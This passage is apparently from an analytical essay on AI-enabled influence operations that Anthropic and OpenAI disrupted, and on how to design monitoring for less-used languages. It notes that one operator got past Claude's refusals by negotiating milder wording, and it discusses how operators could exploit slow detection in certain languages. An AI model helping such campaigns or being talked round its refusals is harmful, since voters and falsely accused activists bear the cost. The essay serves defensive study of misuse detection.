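The Bangladeshi case is the clearest example of a company noticing misuse that few outsiders would have caught. One person in the northern district of Gaibandha used 29 Claude accounts to write fake news supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. A program called "fake_news_3.py" requested the material in batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions.

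Software then turned the text into audio and video for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. A second script could queue YouTube uploads a month or more ahead. The intended viewers were rural party supporters with limited literacy. The operator wanted the stories to be simple "so even village people understand" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The stories accused rival parties and student leaders of being foreign agents or of wanting to govern like the Taliban.

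The operator lived in the country the operation targeted, wrote in its main language and backed one of its parties. Anthropic found no evidence that the party or a foreign state was funding the operation.

The case is weaker evidence that Anthropic's monitoring works well in Bengali. Twenty-nine accounts sending the same request through the same program would stand out in any language. Anthropic doesn't say which signal led it to the operator, but someone writing three false stories a week from a single account would have been much harder to find. Bengali is also one of the most widely spoken languages in the world. Anthropic names no language with few speakers, although the 20 or so languages used by the French agency may include some.

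### A voter-targeting platform in Malaysia

In Malaysia, an Istanbul company called BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri used Claude to build what it described in its documents as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The platform combined census figures, election results and millions of voter records to find the most divisive issues in each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies, especially race, religion and royalty.

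It also managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Each account first behaved like an ordinary user for a warm-up period, and the software regularly renewed its cookies and internet address. A dashboard let the operator choose how many artificial views a politician should receive, and one request was for a million for the sitting prime minister. Claude rewrote real articles under false bylines for an invented news site, "Malaysia Pulse", along with Russian and Chinese state media stories with the original source removed. The company also produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude refused several requests, but the operator sometimes got further by negotiating milder wording.

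Of the nine cases, this one comes closest to a product that someone could develop in one country and sell in others. The voter data would be useless elsewhere, but the software for running fake accounts and rewriting news would work almost anywhere. However, Anthropic does not name a second country where the company used it. The news site's domain dates from 10 May 2026, and the ban came by the end of August, so there was little time to export the finished version. Anthropic published the operation's domains, hosting addresses and code repositories, which investigators can look for in later elections.

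### OpenAI's nine

OpenAI's influence cases come from *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and its February and October reports.

| Month | Operation | Probable origin | Main audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | "Trolling Stone" | Several countries, including Pakistan and Armenia | Argentina | Low Four |
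| February | "No Bell" | Russia | Sub-Saharan Africa | Low Four |
| February | "Fish Food" | Russia | Readers of Russian, English and Spanish | High Three |
| February | "Cyber special operations" | China | Chinese dissidents, Japan | Almost no engagement with the posts found about Japan |
| June | "Data Center Bandwagon" | China | United States, overseas Chinese | One |
| June | "Tech and Tariffs" | China | Mainly the United States | One |
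| August | International Burke Institute | Russia | Readers of English and German | Low Three |
| October | "Dark Clark" | Russia | Latin America | Five |
| October | "Bogus Bylines" | Iran | Readers of small and medium outlets | Four for articles, Two for comments |

Dark Clark was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) calls October's two cases the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI has reported, but two of February's cases were already at the low end of Category Four.

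The United States and China feature less in these cases than one might expect from two American companies. Only three of the 18 cases had a mainly American audience or a Chinese operator. The count rises to six if it includes operations that aimed at Americans among others (the French agency, the Burke Institute and the Iranian bylines). None of the nine influence operations Anthropic reported came from China, although four of its surveillance cases did.

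Operations in places with little oversight also tended to spread further. Trolling Stone, No Bell, Dark Clark and the Central African case all reached Four or Five, while the two operations aimed mainly at Americans stayed at One. The Kenyan operation was an exception and also stayed at One. Planted articles account for much of the gap. NPR reports that OpenAI found the October campaigns reached more people through established media outlets than through fake accounts. This fits the soft-target explanation, because outlets that check little are easier to plant articles in.

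Another possibility is that companies usually publish an obscure case only if it spread, but publish American cases whether or not they spread. The June report suggests this. OpenAI gave two operations with little or no engagement their own report because they attacked American AI policy and OpenAI itself. One of them blamed data centres for high electricity bills, a subject in which OpenAI has a large commercial stake.

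### Outside tips

At least three of the 18 investigations began with an outside tip. The tip came from All Eyes on Wagner in the Central African case, from OpenAI in the Kenyan case, and from Meta in the case of No Bell, an operation that placed pro-Russian articles on African news sites. These are also the three operations aimed mainly at audiences in sub-Saharan Africa.

Three cases are too few to prove that the companies' own monitoring is weak in the region, and OpenAI often doesn't say what prompted an investigation. Anthropic also found the French agency by itself, which is a partial counterexample. Of the at least 8,913 articles that network published, 318 were about DR Congo, and these mostly followed the government's position. But without the three tips, the two companies would have had no published case devoted mainly to the region, at least until their own systems detected one.

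The Kenyan case also shows how AI companies can make it harder for banned users to start again with a competitor, by warning each other about them. OpenAI told Anthropic about a user who kept returning to ChatGPT, and that warning led Anthropic to the Kenyan account. The operator had Claude write posts praising the energy minister in batches of exactly 50, and used the same template to advertise shops.

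Tips make coverage harder to measure, however, because shared cases inflate estimates based on the overlap between two lists.

### Signs that a tactic moved on

The closest example of onward movement involves a Russian organisation called Politology. Anthropic linked the person in Bangui to it and described it as Wagner's influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service probably took over in late 2023. BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту* reports that researchers also name Politology as the organisation behind Dark Clark. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) treats the connection to Prigozhin's network as possible.

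If the link is right, one organisation worked in both central Africa and Latin America and used some similar methods in each. The operator in Bangui forged documents from the police and the defence ministry. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Latin American team made fake leaked documents. But forgery is an old Russian technique, and nothing shows that either team learned it from the other. Both regions are also little monitored, so even a proven transfer between them would not fully match what the proving-ground claim predicts.

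Fish Food, by contrast, is more like an established network offering its services to a new market than a beginner practising. Its operators wrote for accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One of them then asked ChatGPT to help with sales proposals for election interference in Africa, with a budget of up to $600,000 a year for the largest project. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

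The French agency registered its roughly 70 news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and aimed them at large and small countries at the same time, so it did not expand in stages either.

When operators visibly learned something, it was from their target audience. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the campaign went ahead without it, using a clumsy Japanese hashtag that meant roughly "right-wing symbiont". By November, accounts had switched to a more idiomatic version. The operators behind Data Center Bandwagon wrote a plan for testing topics, formats and audiences on Facebook, where they wanted to reach Americans.

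### Why the cases can't give a miss rate

None of this shows how much the companies miss. Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The number of published cases from small settings is the product of three things:

published cases = real operations × coverage × share that the company publishes

Suppose a company detects 20 operations in small settings and publishes five of them. Those 20 could be 80% of 25 operations or 5% of 400. A reader who sees only the five published cases can't tell whether the company's coverage is excellent or very poor.

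The companies could show more about their coverage by publishing figures they already hold or could easily collect. They don't publish detections by language, and Anthropic doesn't name the language in four of its nine cases. They also don't say how often an outsider reported an operation that their own systems had missed.

The published cases also lack dates for the first activity and the ban, though readers can sometimes work out the minimum time between them. A former editor of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's September report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the ban came at least nine weeks after the vote. Readers can't tell whether the Bangladeshi operation's 100 or so batches took a week or a year. Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they could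 build an audience, and dates would let outsiders check how often it acted that quickly.

### When sentinel monitoring pays

Sentinel monitoring can be worth paying for even if small settings predict nothing about large ones. Its yearly value is roughly

L + t × a × H − C

Here L is the harm it prevents in the small settings and C is the cost. The middle term is the value of early warning, where t is the number of tactics that move each year from a watched small setting to a large one, a is the chance that a warning arrives in time, and H is the harm that a timely warning prevents.

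Suppose a programme costs $1 million and prevents $600,000 of local harm a year. Suppose also that a warning has a 20% chance of arriving in time, and that a timely warning prevents $5 million of harm elsewhere. The programme then breaks even if t is 0.4, or two tactics every five years. If it prevents $1 million of local harm a year, it pays for itself without any early warning.

The proving-ground claim therefore matters most when protecting local people isn't enough to justify a programme's cost. The published cases contain no clear example of a tactic that would count towards t, so a company justifying such a programme today should rely mainly on the protection it gives people in Bangladesh or Kenya. The harm from a false rumour before a Kenyan election is hard to price in dollars, and American companies may undervalue it.

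### A workable design

A company that samples conversations in proportion to use will learn little about misuse in less-used languages. If it reads 100,000 conversations and one in 2,000 is in Latvian, it gets only 50 in Latvian. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a random sample of n conversations contains no misuse, the true rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Finding no misuse in those 50 conversations would rule out only rates above 6%. Finding none in a fixed sample of 3,000 per chosen language would lower that limit to 0.1%, or to 0.2% if readers recognise only half of the cases they see.

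Sampling accounts works better for finding operations, but only large ones. Suppose that 10,000 accounts write in Bengali and the company checks 500 at random, so that each has a 5% chance of selection. The chance that all 29 of the Gaibandha operator's accounts escape is

0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.23

The company would therefore find at least one of them 77% of the time, but a person with a single account would go undetected 95% of the time. To catch such people, the company also needs to run targeted searches before elections. These searches take little computing power.

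Local partners, such as fact-checkers, journalists or university researchers, can tell the company what to search for, as All Eyes on Wagner did. The company should pay them, because otherwise the places with the fewest such people will send the fewest tips. The company also needs a named contact who answers them, because a partner who gets no reply for two months will probably stop writing.

Partners could also help measure the miss rate by running mock campaigns in their own language, with the company's permission but without telling the investigators, and counting how many the company caught. If it caught 6 of 20, its estimated coverage would be 30%, though with so few trials the true figure could be from about 12% to 54%. Even such a rough estimate would be far more informative than a list of bans.

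Finally, the company should publish detection times, giving the dates of the first known activity, the first alert, the ban and the warning to others for each case. Because the company's logs record use directly, the dates could also be used to test whether tactics appear earlier in small settings. Publishing too much detail would be risky, since an operator who learned that detection takes 200 days in Latvian and 10 in German could choose to work in Latvian. The company could instead give outside auditors the full figures and later publish figures combined by language group.

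### Surveillance and mistaken accusations

Governments watch dissidents by collecting posts, sorting people by politics and briefing officials, so a sentinel programme that scored opinions would be uncomfortably similar. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial system to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf into groups such as clerical, military and rural, and to record their political leanings. Another customer had Claude score 15 to 30 or more news articles a day by political sensitivity for briefings to the Chinese government.

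The company should therefore look for deception, such as one person posing as many, and not for opinions. Small communities need extra care because even an anonymous summary can identify people. If a language has 400 users and six of them are planning a strike at the country's only mine, a sentence about "miners discussing a strike" may be enough for their employer to identify them. The company should delete clean samples quickly and refuse to share them with governments.

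Activists are easy to mistake for influence operators, since they also repeat slogans, hide their names and use VPNs. Suppose a country has 10,000 users, of whom 10 are operators and 200 are activists, and a classifier flags 80% of the operators, 5% of the activists and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 8 operators, 10 activists and about 10 other people, so most of those flagged would have done nothing wrong.

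Deliberate impersonation makes investigators more likely to blame the wrong people. The MEK-linked operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then chat with his contacts in his name. An investigator who relied on the name and writing style would accuse the activist. The UAE-linked operator used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. In Latin America, the employees of Dark Clark's fake research centre worked in good faith, so publishing a staff list would have wrongly identified innocent people as Russian agents.

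People can also use tips to attack others. The Chinese user in OpenAI's February report claimed that operators had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, though OpenAI couldn't confirm why. A monitoring programme that trusts every local complaint would give such operators another way to silence critics.

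Choosing partners is also risky. The Turkish company in the Malaysian case presented its platform as a defence against disinformation and sought a contract with the national communications regulator. Anthropic found no evidence that it won the contract, but an AI company looking for a local monitoring partner might have received the same pitch. Giving an operator's identity to the authorities is also more dangerous if the authorities are the operator's political opponents, as they may be in Bangladesh.

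A ban should therefore wait until someone who knows the country has read the evidence, unless people are in immediate danger. The user should also be able to appeal in their own language to someone other than the person who approved the ban. For a language with few speakers, that means finding at least two people whom both the company and the community can trust.
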